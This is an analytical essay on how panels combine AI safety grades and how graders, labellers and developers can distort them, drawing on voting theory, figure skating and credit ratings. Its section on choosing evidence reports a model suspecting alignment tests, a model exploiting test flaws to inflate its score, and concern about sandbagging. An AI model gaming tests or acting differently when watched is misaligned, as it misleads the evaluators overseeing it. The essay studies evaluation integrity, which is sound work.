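On the full scale, the median has a lower error than the mean only when graders put more than two thirds of the weight on their own reading. The mean on a shortened scale has the lowest error in every row. Shortening the median's scale as well, to between 3 and 7, reduces its error in the last row to 0.86, which is still higher than the shortened mean's 0.67.

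To choose the right scale, an organiser needs to know how the graders' readings are distributed and how much each grader trusts their own reading. None of these graders is trying to inflate the grade. The case for averaging is strongest for a panel whose members want the right answer and have seen different parts of the evidence.

### The grader who alone finds a flaw

Evidence about safety is often spread unevenly among graders. Six graders might run the usual tests and believe the model deserves a 7, while the seventh tries an unusual attack, gets past all the safeguards, and believes it deserves a 1. If all seven report what they believe, the median and the trimmed mean are both 7, and the mean falls only to 6.14. Yet if the other six had seen the attack, they might all have reported 1.

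The one grader who knows what's wrong looks like a deflator or one of Galton's cranks to anyone who sees only the seven grades. The median gives this grader no extra influence, for the same reason it gives cranks none.

Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, and each of seven graders has an independent 20% chance of finding it if it exists. Nobody finds a flaw that isn't there. At least one grader will find the flaw in 79% of the flawed models. But if everyone votes sincerely, the median fails a model only when at least four graders have found the flaw, which happens in about 3% of flawed models. The panel passes the other 97%, including most of those in which a grader found the flaw.

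Sincere voting, where each grader reports what they found, isn't an equilibrium here. If a grader found nothing, their vote changes the result only when exactly three others failed the model. Those three would have failed it only after finding a flaw, so the grader should fail it too. In one equilibrium, three graders fail every model and the other four report what they find. A model then fails if any of those four finds a flaw, and the panel catches 59% of the dangerous models, but it would be hard to defend having three graders who fail everything.

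Taking the lowest report would catch all 79%, because only one grader needs to find the flaw. This rule did badly in the jury example because tests there could wrongly fail a safe model, whereas here a discovered flaw is conclusive. An organiser would still need to check that the flaw is real before letting one grader's report decide the result.

### Discussion before grading

The simplest remedy is for the grader who found the attack to show it to the others. If they repeat it and it works, their honest grades fall too, and the median falls with them, so the organiser doesn't need a different rule.

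Jury theorists made a similar reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the earlier jury models. Gershkov and colleagues also note that if each person's evidence can take only two forms, such as "found a flaw" or "found none", an initial discussion can reveal everyone's evidence in equilibrium.

Graders have more opportunity to mislead when evidence comes in degrees. Suppose three graders have readings of 4, 5 and 8, and each puts half the weight on their own reading and splits the rest equally between the other two. If they all knew the true readings, they would prefer final grades of 5.25, 5.5 and 6.25, and the median would be 5.5. If the grader with a reading of 8 claims in discussion that it was 10, the middle grader's preferred grade rises to 6. The median rises to 6 as well, which is closer to the 6.25 that the exaggerating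 grader wants.

Gershkov and colleagues prove more generally that when preferences are neither fully private nor fully shared and there are at least three possible results, no rule can both make honesty an equilibrium and always choose what the middle grader would want if all the evidence were known.

An interested grader has even more to gain from discussion. On the original panel of seven, the grader at 7 can't raise the median by exaggerating, but can raise it from 5 to 6 by reassuring the others enough that each honestly grades one point higher. The limit of three inflators offers no protection, because the other six sincerely believe their higher grades.

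A grader who wants to inflate the grade can also keep quiet about a flaw, or claim to have searched hard and found nothing. Colleagues can rerun an attack that someone says works, but they can't easily check how hard someone searched. Sharing test records is therefore more useful than sharing opinions. After the discussion, graders should still submit their final grades secretly.

### Graders who care about their own report

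The first premise is that graders care only about the final grade, but many have reasons to care about the grade they report. A reviewer may want a reputation for sound judgement, which colleagues may measure by how often the reviewer agrees with them. A junior member may be afraid to stand out. An organiser may pay graders, or invite them back, according to how close their grades are to the consensus.

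Suppose each grader reports a number halfway between their honest grade and the median they expect. If seven graders' honest grades are 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and they all expect a median of 5, they report 4, 4.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The median is still 5, but the spread has halved, so the panel looks more certain than it is. On another panel, a grader who alone has found a flaw might have an honest grade of 1 but expect a median of 7. That grader reports 4, which looks like mild concern.

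The median moves when graders expect the wrong result. If a model got a 7 last year, and every grader now thinks it deserves a 3 but expects the others to repeat the 7, they all report 5.

If graders care only about being close to the consensus, any grade can become the consensus. When the final grade is the median, a grader who cares only about that grade loses nothing by breaking away from such a consensus, but a grader paid for agreement loses money.

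**Speaking in turn.** Graders who announce their grades one after another can copy each other even if they care only about the truth. With the same 70% tests, if the first two graders pass a model, the third should pass it even after a failing test, because two passes outweigh one failure. Every later grader is in the same position, so votes from the third onward add no information. Economists call this an *informational cascade*. If graders follow their own test whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, seven speaking in turn pass 16.6% of dangerous models, compared with 12.6% for seven voting secretly.

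Ancient Jewish law had a partial safeguard against judges deferring to their seniors. In capital cases before the Sanhedrin, the most junior judges voted first. The court also acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, explains this rule as protection against a court that someone else controls. Judges in such a court vote as they are told, so a unanimous vote may be a sign of outside control, while a single dissent suggests that the judges were free.

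In Dewan's model, a captured court is always unanimous. If seven graders each use a test that is right 70% of the time, his formula makes a six-to-one vote in an AI model's favour 69 times as likely when the AI is safe as when it is dangerous. For a unanimous pass, the ratio is 377 if the panel is certainly free, but it drops to about 9 if there is even a 1% chance that the panel was captured. The unanimous pass is then much weaker evidence of safety than the pass with one dissenter.

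The dissenter may still be wrong, and a developer who knew the argument could arrange for one critical grade. But the argument is still a reason to publish individual grades, since the median is the same whether all seven graders give a pass or only six do.

### Strategic labellers in fine-tuning

Graders who want their own report to be chosen can make the median useless. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies this problem among people who compare pairs of chatbot answers to provide preference data for training the chatbot.

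In their model, at least two labellers work through *T* rounds. For each pair of answers, a labeller privately estimates the probability that the first answer is better, and reports a probability that may differ from that estimate. The system combines the reports, trains on the result, and later learns which answer customers preferred.

Labellers want influence, which Hao and Duan measure as the total weight the system gives their reports over all rounds. Under the median, the chosen report gets all the weight. Conitzer and colleagues recommended the median for evaluators who want the result to be close to their own rating. Hao and Duan's labellers would rather have their own number chosen, even if it is not what they believe.

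Suppose one labeller believes 0.3 and all the others report 0.8. Reporting 0.3 gives that labeller no chance of being the median, while reporting 0.8 gives the same chance as everyone else, so the labeller reports 0.8. The same argument works for any number, and Hao and Duan conclude that all reports converge on an arbitrary point between 0 and 1.

The proof shows that no labeller gains by leaving such a point, so it is an equilibrium. It doesn't show how labellers would settle on one, or that no other equilibrium exists. It also holds only with at least three labellers, because with two the system always takes the lower report and each could gain by reporting below the other.

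Hao and Duan measure the damage as *regret*:

regret = (system's total squared error) − (total squared error of the best single labeller)

They construct a case in which one labeller is always right and the median's squared error is at least one half in every round. The regret after *T* rounds is at least *T* ÷ 2, or 50 after 100 rounds and 500 after 1,000, so the system never becomes as accurate as its best labeller. A similar case gives the same result for the plain average. Both are worst cases, and they don't show how large the loss would be with typical labellers.

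Their alternative is a weighted average that reduces each labeller's weight after every round in proportion to their squared error. Labellers minimise their expected squared error by reporting the probability they believe, so honesty now gives them the most influence. After *T* rounds with *N* labellers, the regret is at most 3√(*T* ln *N* ÷ 2). With 100 labellers, that limit averages 0.46 per round after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 10,000.

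Simulations agreed with these results. They used real Reddit posts, but the researchers generated the labellers' preferences and the correct answers at random, so the simulations don't test how people behave.

The alternative works because customers soon reveal which answer they prefer. But a safety panel may wait years to learn whether a model was dangerous, and if a low grade keeps the model from being released, the panel may never find out.

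## Rankings, pass thresholds and several criteria

A reviewer for the AI Safety Index may grade nine companies at once, and the published results rank them. The first premise, that graders care only about one final grade, is hard to defend for a panel like this. A grader may want one company to finish ahead of another, or may care only whether a model reaches a pass mark.

### Rankings

Suppose five graders assess two models, and the organiser ranks the models by their medians.

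| Model | Reported grades | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 |
| B | 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 7 |

One grader gave A the 9 and B the 8, and wants A to finish first. Raising the 9 to a 10 would not change A's median, because the 9 is already above it. But the grader can lower B's median by reporting 0 instead of 8. B's grades become 0, 4, 5, 7 and 9, its median drops to 5, and A wins by 6 to 5. Reporting 5 would have the same effect. Reporting 6 would produce a tie, because B would then have the same five grades as A.

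Suppose a grader thinks A deserves a higher grade than B, but B's final grade is higher. Balinski and Laraki call a rule *strategy-proof in ranking* if such a grader can neither raise A's final grade nor lower B's. Their Theorem 14 shows that no rule meeting their six conditions has this property. Replacing the median with the lowest or highest report doesn't help, because any such grader could lower B's grade under the first rule and raise A's under the second.

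The theorem also identifies a weaker protection that only the order functions offer. They are *partially* strategy-proof in ranking, which means that a grader who disagrees with the order may be able to raise A's final grade or lower B's, but not both. Under the median, only a grader at or below A's final grade can raise it, and only a grader at or above B's final grade can lower it. Since B's final grade is higher than A's, anyone who could do both must have graded B above A, and so agrees with the order. Under the mean, our grader can do both by reporting 10 for A and 0 for B, which moves A from 6.2 to 6.4 and B from 6.6 to 5.

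Scores from a 2001 figure skating championship show how much this partial protection helps. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki examined the marks that nine judges gave the leading six men in the short program. The table adds the medians of those marks.

| Skater | Judge 2's mark | Average of nine marks | Median of nine marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldredge | 11.6 | 11.42 | 11.4 |
| Li | 11.2 | 10.93 | 10.9 |
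| Savoie | 10.8 | 10.81 | 10.8 |
| Weiss | 11.1 | 10.73 | 10.8 |
| Honda | 11.2 | 10.72 | 10.8 |
| Tamura | 10.8 | 10.64 | 10.7 |

Judge 2 thought that Honda should finish ahead of Weiss, and Weiss ahead of Savoie. If averages decided the result, she could make the final ranking match her entire order by changing each of her marks by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Balinski and Laraki found that each of the nine judges, acting alone, could have done the same for their own order.

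Their alternative is *majority judgment*, which ranks competitors by their medians. To break a tie, it removes one median grade from each tied competitor, compares the medians of the remaining grades, and repeats this until they differ. Here Savoie, Honda and Weiss tie at 10.8, and the tie-break puts them in that order. Judge 2 can still get the order she wants by lowering only Savoie's mark, from 10.8 to 10.6. His median stays at 10.8, but he now loses both tie-breaks. Under the averages, she would have had to falsify her marks by about a full point in total.

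Majority judgment does stop Judge 6, who ranked Tamura second and Li third, from putting Tamura ahead of Li. Tamura's median stays at 10.7 however high Judge 6 marks him, and Li's stays at 10.9 however low Judge 6 marks him. The method protects the order best when the medians are far apart. Ties will be common on a safety panel that uses letter grades, and in a tie-break a grade can affect the result even if it can't change the median.

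Skating also shows why an organiser should collect grades instead of rankings. Until 1998, the International Skating Union turned each judge's marks into a ranking and gave each skater their median place. A skater's place depends on who else is competing. At the 1997 men's European championships, Zagorodniuk was second and Candeloro third until Vlascenko skated. Vlascenko finished sixth, but his performance made the other two swap places. Under median grades, a new competitor can't reverse the order of two others, because each competitor's final grade depends only on the grades they received.

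### Pass thresholds

Suppose a regulator allows a model to be sold only if its final grade is at least 6. On the panel of seven, with honest grades of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, three graders give at least 6. The median reaches 6 only if at least four graders do, so it works as a majority vote on passing. If any of the four lower graders becomes an inflator, the median rises from 5 to 6 and the model passes.

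If the pass mark is 6, a grader who cares only about passing is equally happy with a 6 or a 10. This preference doesn't fit the strict definition of single-peaked, but the median still gives the grader no reason to vote against their own wish. Someone who wants the model to pass can report any grade from 6 up, someone who wants it to fail can report any grade below 6, and no other report does better. The organiser therefore learns little from the exact number. Under the mean, both graders would have a reason to report the ends of the scale, and a model could pass even though most of the panel would fail it. For example, four reports of 5 and three of 10 have a mean of 7.14.

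Graders have more reason to lie when the model is close to the pass threshold. Suppose a grader gains if the model passes but dislikes lying, in proportion to the number of points misreported. The lie changes the result only if exactly three of the other six graders report 6 or more. The probability of that split is 31% if each of the six independently has a 50% chance of reporting 6 or more, but only 1.5% if each has a 90% chance or a 10% chance.

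If *G* is ten times *c*, graders of the borderline model would lie by up to three points to pass it. That is enough for graders who believe it deserves a 3, 4 or 5 to give it a passing grade. Graders wouldn't lie by even one point about a model that nearly everyone would pass or nearly everyone would fail.

A pass mark therefore reduces graders' incentive to misreport clear cases and concentrates it on doubtful ones, where an accurate grade matters most. The easiest lie is for a grader who believes a model deserves a 5 to report a 6. An organiser with records of many models could check whether reports of exactly 6 are suspiciously common, although honest graders may also round up a 5 they are unsure about.

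A pass mark can also give a fairly conscientious grader a preference with two peaks. Suppose a grader believes the evidence supports a 3 and loses one point of satisfaction for each point between the final grade and 3, but gains five if the model passes. A final grade of 6, which passes, is then worth 2, while a 3 is worth 0 and a 5, which fails, is worth −2. If the other six graders report 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5, the model can't pass whatever this grader reports. Reporting the favourite grade of 6 leaves the median at 5, while reporting 3 lowers it to 3, which the grader prefers.

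### Several criteria

Many safety assessments cover several criteria, such as the six domains of the AI Safety Index. An organiser could take the median in each criterion separately, which is called the *coordinate-wise median*. This method is strategy-proof if graders have single-peaked preferences in each criterion and those preferences are *separable*, meaning that the grade someone wants in one criterion doesn't depend on the result in another.

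A grader who cares about an overall score no longer has separable preferences. Suppose five graders assess a company's safeguards and its governance, and the organiser averages the two medians. One grader believes the company deserves 8 for safeguards and 2 for governance, and wants the overall score to be 5. The others report 3, 4, 5 and 6 for safeguards and 1, 4, 6 and 7 for governance. If the first grader reports honestly, the medians are 5 and 4, and the overall score is 4.5. If the first grader reports 5 for governance, that median rises to 5 and so does the overall score.

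This grader wants an accurate overall score and misreports to get it. An inflator, who wants the score on every criterion to be as high as possible, has separable preferences and reports 10 on each.

The organiser could instead have each grader average their own two grades, and then take the median of those averages. Our grader would then have no reason to misreport. But the two procedures can give very different results. Suppose three graders report 9 and 1, 1 and 9, and 9 and 9. The median for each criterion is 9, so the overall score is 9. The graders' own averages are 5, 5 and 9, with a median of 5. If the organiser used means throughout, both procedures would always give the same score, which in this example is 6.33.

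Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which the same problem arises with yes-or-no judgements. Three evaluators agree that an AI system should give an answer only if the answer is both safe and helpful.

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority's three judgements contradict one another. If the organiser takes the majority on each criterion and then applies the agreed rule, the system gives the answer. Evaluator 1, who thinks it shouldn't, can prevent this by falsely calling the answer unsafe. If the evaluators vote directly on whether the system should give the answer, nobody gains by lying, but the organiser doesn't learn what is wrong with the answer.

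Conitzer and colleagues note that a common remedy is to consider only consistent sets of judgements and choose the one closest to what people reported. If closeness is measured by the number of disagreements, this doesn't settle the example, because three of the four consistent sets tie, each disagreeing with four of the nine reported judgements.

The contradiction can be more serious on a larger panel. Suppose seven graders assess six domains, and a model must be sound in all six. Each grader finds one serious failure, and no more than two graders find theirs in the same domain. At least five graders then rate each domain as sound. The median rating is therefore sound in all six domains, although all seven graders believe the model is unsafe.

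Criterion-by-criterion medians can also be used when unsure graders report a range instead of a single grade. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2026) proves that a strategy-proof rule must combine the lower ends of the ranges separately from the upper ends. This holds for a version of single-peaked preferences in which a grader never dislikes moving both ends closer to their ideal range. Taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends is strategy-proof, unlike averaging them.

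In one of Miller's examples, three people report the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5. The median lower end is 2 and the median upper end is 5, so the final range is 2 to 5. It includes 3.5, which only one of the three considered acceptable. A safety grade reported as such a range can therefore include values that most graders don't accept.

### Strategy-proof learning from human feedback

AI developers face a version of the several-criteria problem when they train a model on people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, labellers compare pairs of answers, and the developer estimates what the labellers value and trains the model to produce more of it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who misreport their comparisons to change how the trained model behaves. Unlike Hao and Duan's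 labellers, who wanted influence over the reports, these labellers care about the resulting model.

Each labeller weights several features of an answer and values the answer by the weighted sum of those features. A small example from the paper shows how someone could exploit a developer who maximises the labellers' total satisfaction. The example has two features, which we can call caution and helpfulness. Labeller 1 values only caution, labeller 2 values only helpfulness, and the developer can choose between two ways for the model to behave.

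| Behaviour | Caution (value to labeller 1) | Helpfulness (value to labeller 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *b* | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the developer chooses *a*. If labeller 1 instead pretends to dislike helpfulness as much as labeller 2 likes it, the two weights on helpfulness cancel out, only caution counts, and the developer chooses *b*. Labeller 1 gains 0.25 and labeller 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

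Without further assumptions, any exactly strategy-proof method with *k* labellers achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of method can serve the group badly.

Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It estimates each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature separately. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. With high probability, the most a labeller can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to

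κ × √(*d* ÷ *n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

The average satisfaction that the group loses, compared with the best possible behaviour, is at most roughly proportional to

√(*d* ÷ *k*) + κ\* × *k* × √(*d* ÷ *n*),

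where κ\* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. More labellers shrink the first term but enlarge the second. A developer who doubles their number must collect four times as many comparisons from each one to stop the second term growing, or eight times as many in total.

The first term relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the group grows. This assumption is reasonable if labellers' views are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. If 40% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0, however many labellers there are.

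The guarantee also requires that the developer can produce every combination of feature scores within a certain range, so that more of one feature never forces less of another. This assumption serves the same purpose as separable preferences do for a panel. It fails if making a model more cautious also makes it refuse harmless requests, a kind of conflict labellers are likely to disagree about.

### Trades between graders

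Even with separable preferences, graders can manipulate medians by cooperating. Balinski and Laraki claim that order functions also protect against groups, but their claim is about a single final grade. A median rises only if at least one grader at or below it reports a higher grade. That grader doesn't want the median to rise, so the members of a group that raises it can't all gain.

In *Majority judgment and strategy-proofness*, Vannucci (2019) considers the whole list of final grades. He proves that majority judgment is strategy-proof for individuals with a wide class of single-peaked preferences, but not for coalitions. Graders in a coalition can each accept a slightly worse result on one model in return for a larger gain on another.

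| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1's honest grade | 8 | 4 |
| Grader 2's honest grade | 4 | 8 |
| Grader 3's honest grade | 5 | 5 |
| Median if everyone is honest | 5 | 5 |
| Median if graders 1 and 2 trade | 8 | 8 |

Grader 1 cares three times as much about errors in model X's grade as about errors in model Y's, and grader 2 has the opposite priorities. With honest reports, X's grade is three points from what grader 1 believes it deserves and Y's is one point away, so grader 1's weighted error is 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. If grader 2 reports 8 for X and grader 1 reports 8 for Y, the weighted error falls to 4 for both of them. Both models then get an 8, although for each model, two of the three graders believe it deserves 5 or less.

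Each trader would do even better by breaking the agreement. If grader 2 reports 8 for X as promised but grader 1 honestly reports 4 for Y, grader 1's weighted error is only 1. Both therefore have a reason to cheat in a single secret vote. A panel that meets repeatedly is more vulnerable to vote trading, since a grader who breaks a promise this year may get no help next year. Keeping the individual reports secret may not prevent such trades. If grader 1 sees that X got an 8 and knows that grader 3 had a low opinion of it, grader 1 can infer that grader 2 kept the bargain.

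The median even gives graders an extra reason to trade. A grader above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, as they could with the mean, so they have to get a colleague who is at or below it to grade higher.

An outsider can also pay graders to cooperate. Yang's *The Complexity of Control and Bribery in Majority Judgment* examines how hard it is to work out which voters to bribe, leaving tie-breaks aside. When the briber can bribe only a limited number of voters, working out how to make a chosen candidate win is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large election. Working out how to make a candidate lose is easy, and both problems are easy if the briber pays for each changed grade separately. The NP-hardness doesn't protect a small panel, because someone who can afford to bribe up to three of seven graders has only 63 possible groups to consider.

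### Figure skating

The best-known case of suspected trading among judges is the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics. A Russian pair won gold and a Canadian pair silver, although most of the public and many experts thought the Canadians had skated better. A French judge confessed to favouring the Russians under pressure from her superiors, but later denied it. Balinski and Laraki quote a statistical analysis that concluded judges appeared to trade votes or judge in blocs, with the United States, Canada, Germany and Italy on one side and Russia, Ukraine, France and Poland on the other.

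After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union changed its judging system and stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It hoped this would disrupt collusion by making it harder for judges to check whether others had kept their promises. The economist Zitzewitz tested whether it did in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, using the *compatriot-judge effect*, the advantage skaters have when a judge from their own country is on the panel. The effect combines that judge's favouritism with any help other judges give through vote trades.

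According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, Zitzewitz used data from 16 competitions between 2000 and 2002, when the judges' identities were public, and 23 events between 2002 and 2004, after the reforms. Zitzewitz found that the effect increased slightly in the later period.

This comparison can't show that secrecy caused the increase, because the union also changed how it combined the marks, replacing rankings with averaged grades. It also can't separate trading from plain favouritism. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that anonymity would reduce the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel. Anonymity also left the public unable to check individual judges, and Science News reports that Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's scores again.

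Judges sometimes respond to a biased colleague by resisting the bias rather than by trading votes. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) contrasts skating with ski jumping, where judges do this to keep the result fair. But Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) still reports a bias in ski jumping of at least 0.3 style points in favour of athletes with a compatriot on the jury, enough to change almost 20% of final rankings.

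The AI Safety Index has some of the conditions that make trading grades possible, since its reviewers grade several companies each time and most reviewers return for the next edition. Nothing suggests that they have traded grades, but individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't run the kind of test that Zitzewitz ran on skating before the reforms.

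## Developers who choose the graders, the evidence or what is published

The fifth premise is that nobody with a stake in the grade picks the panel or the evidence. A developer who picks either, or who decides which finished evaluations the public sees, can raise a median without any grader lying.

### Choosing graders

Replacing two severe graders with mild ones raised the median of the panel of seven from 5 to 6, but one replacement would have been enough. If another grader who gives 7 replaces the one who gave 3, the grades are 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the median is already 6. A second replacement leaves the median at 6, and a third raises it to 7. It can't go higher, because the median of honest grades can't exceed the most favourable opinion that any of the graders sincerely holds.

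Up to that ceiling, a friendly appointee is as useful to the developer as a corrupt one, and much safer, because investigators who read every message the graders sent would find nothing wrong. The developer doesn't need to ask candidates what they think of the new model, since their grades for earlier models are probably a good enough guide.

Economists have studied the same problem in credit ratings. A company that issues bonds pays an agency such as Moody's or S&P to grade how likely the bonds are to be repaid, with AAA as the top grade. In *ratings shopping*, an issuer hears several agencies' opinions and pays only for the ones it likes.

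Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled honest agencies that each make an unbiased but imprecise estimate of an asset's quality. The issuer discloses only the most favourable estimate, and investors don't allow for this selection. Agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so the issuer gains little by choosing among their ratings. They disagree more about complex assets, so the disclosed ratings are too high on average.

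If two graders make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the higher of their grades exceeds the truth by 0.56σ on average. That is 0.11 points if σ is 0.2, and 1.13 points if σ is 2. A new kind of AI system is more like the complex asset than the simple one. Adding more agencies increases the excess, because the issuer has more opinions to choose from.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) dropped the assumption that rating agencies are honest in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, an agency earns its fee only if the issuer buys the rating, and it loses reputation if an asset it rated highly later fails. Agencies inflate ratings when the fee outweighs that risk, which is most likely during booms and when many investors take ratings at face value. Competition can make this worse because an issuer who dislikes one agency's rating can go to another.

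Events before the 2008 financial crisis fit both models to some extent. A United States Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that more than 90% of the AAA ratings given to subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 were later cut to junk. The downgrades show how badly the ratings failed but not why, since agencies that sincerely misjudged the housing market would have failed too.

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of issuers shopping for ratings from that of agencies competing through leniency. If issuers were shopping, securities with only one rating should have done worse than those with two, because the missing rating was probably the harsher one. He, Qian and Strahan found this pattern in mortgage-backed securities rated below AAA. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found the opposite for collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts.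 AAA portions with two top ratings did worse than those with one, which suggests that agencies matched each other's leniency to keep business. In an earlier study of 916 such securities, Griffin and Tang found that one leading agency often allowed larger AAA portions than its own model supported. When they corrected for these and other departures from the agency's standards, the AAA portions had, on average, only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating.

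An organiser of safety grades would need different remedies for biased ratings and for ratings shopping. Agencies that bend their own ratings have a stake in the result. Ratings shopping can happen even when every agency is honest, as long as the agencies disagree and the customer can choose between them.

### Choosing evidence

Even a panel chosen without the developer's involvement depends on the evidence it is given. If every grader sees the same flattering selection, no way of combining their grades can correct for it.

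Graders may judge a test result differently if they can see a model's reasoning as well as its answers. The evaluator Apollo Research recently tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison samples. This doesn't prove that the model would behave differently outside a test, but it is a reason to be less reassured by the answers. A panel of seven graders who saw only the answers wouldn't have had that reason, and their grades wouldn't have shown that evidence was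 missing.

The same document describes a larger error in the evaluator METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of task an AI model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Seven graders who had seen only the first figure would all have been misled in the same direction.

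A developer can also influence a result by controlling the resources an evaluator gets. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A developer who wanted a low dangerous-capability score might therefore get one by giving an honest evaluator a small token budget. OpenAI treats such avoidable underperformance as a measurement failure, and recommends that evaluators report a score as a lower bound if more effort would have raised it.

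Access has improved for some evaluators. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", so it couldn't rule out deliberate underperformance. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes this warning and METR's complaint that it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo have been able to use reasoning traces in their evaluations of OpenAI's models. Outside testers of GPT-5 also received early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, and some of OpenAI's own test results, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

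Most evaluators appear to get less access than this. Uuk cites a January 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues, which found that outside evaluators can typically only send a model inputs and read its outputs. They can't examine its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal activity.

Sometimes the developer also produces the evidence that outsiders review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment and skills to run these experiments, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. It changed the procedure in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Reviewers in this position can find flaws in the method, but they would have more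 trouble detecting omitted results.

**Why developers control access.** Developers have good reasons to limit access to their models. Model weights are valuable and dangerous in the wrong hands, and each extra copy could be stolen. A version without safeguards may help a tester with the harmful tasks the safeguards exist to prevent. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as their training data.

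The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, states these reasons as general principles. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it says that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary and must show that they can protect it before receiving it. It also notes that few organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely. Under its approach, developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, choosing the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

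The security argument is strongest for letting a developer control what information leaves its premises. An evaluator who reads documents there without copying them can review a lot of material and take little of it away. Security is a weaker reason for letting the developer decide which documents are relevant, since whoever decides can leave out a bad result without breaching any security rule.

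### Marking a developer down for silence

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the choice graders face when they know that information is missing. If they make a best guess, a developer doing worse than that guess is better off keeping quiet. If they give a low score for withholding information, developers have a reason to disclose it, but the score is no longer an estimate of how safe the developer is.

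Buck's example is AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies. It initially rated Google's security poorly because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. Buck suggests that a developer can exploit this by saying, especially to its own employees, that the grader has no idea what is going on.

Economic theory gives some support to graders who prefer to guess. If disclosure is free and everyone knows that the developer has the information, the best developers disclose first. That lowers the average quality of those still silent, so the next best have a reason to disclose too, and this continues until only the worst is silent. Graders making a fair guess would then give a silent developer a low grade.

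Disclosing security measures also hurts a developer, though, because attackers and competitors read the disclosures too. Suppose five developers deserve security grades of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and disclosure hurts each of them by the equivalent of two points. A fair grader gives every silent developer the average of the silent group. The developers at 7 and 9 disclose, but the other three do better by staying silent, and each gets (2 + 4 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3.67. That grade is too high for the worst developer and too low for the other two.

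If developers who disclosed nothing got a 0 instead, those who deserve a 4 or 5 would disclose as well. But a developer who deserves a 9 and is legally required to keep the details secret would also get a 0.

When graders differ in how they score information a developer hasn't disclosed, the median depends on which approach has a majority. If four of seven graders guess a 4 and the other three give a 0 for non-disclosure, the median is 4. If one of the four changes approach, the median drops to 0, although nobody has learned anything about the developer's security. An organiser can avoid this by deciding the approach in advance, or by asking for two grades, one for the developer's safety and one for its openness.

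### Publishing the best of several evaluations

A developer who can't choose the graders or the evidence may still be able to order several evaluations and publish only the most favorable one, which amounts to choosing the panel after seeing the grades.

If a model deserves a grade μ and *n* evaluations have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, then

expected best grade = μ + σ × *m*(*n*),

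where *m*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the results for a model that deserves a 5, when σ is one point and the pass mark is 6.

| Evaluations obtained | Expected best grade | Chance that at least one passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 16% |
| 2 | 5.56 | 29% |
| 5 | 6.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 6.54 | 82% |
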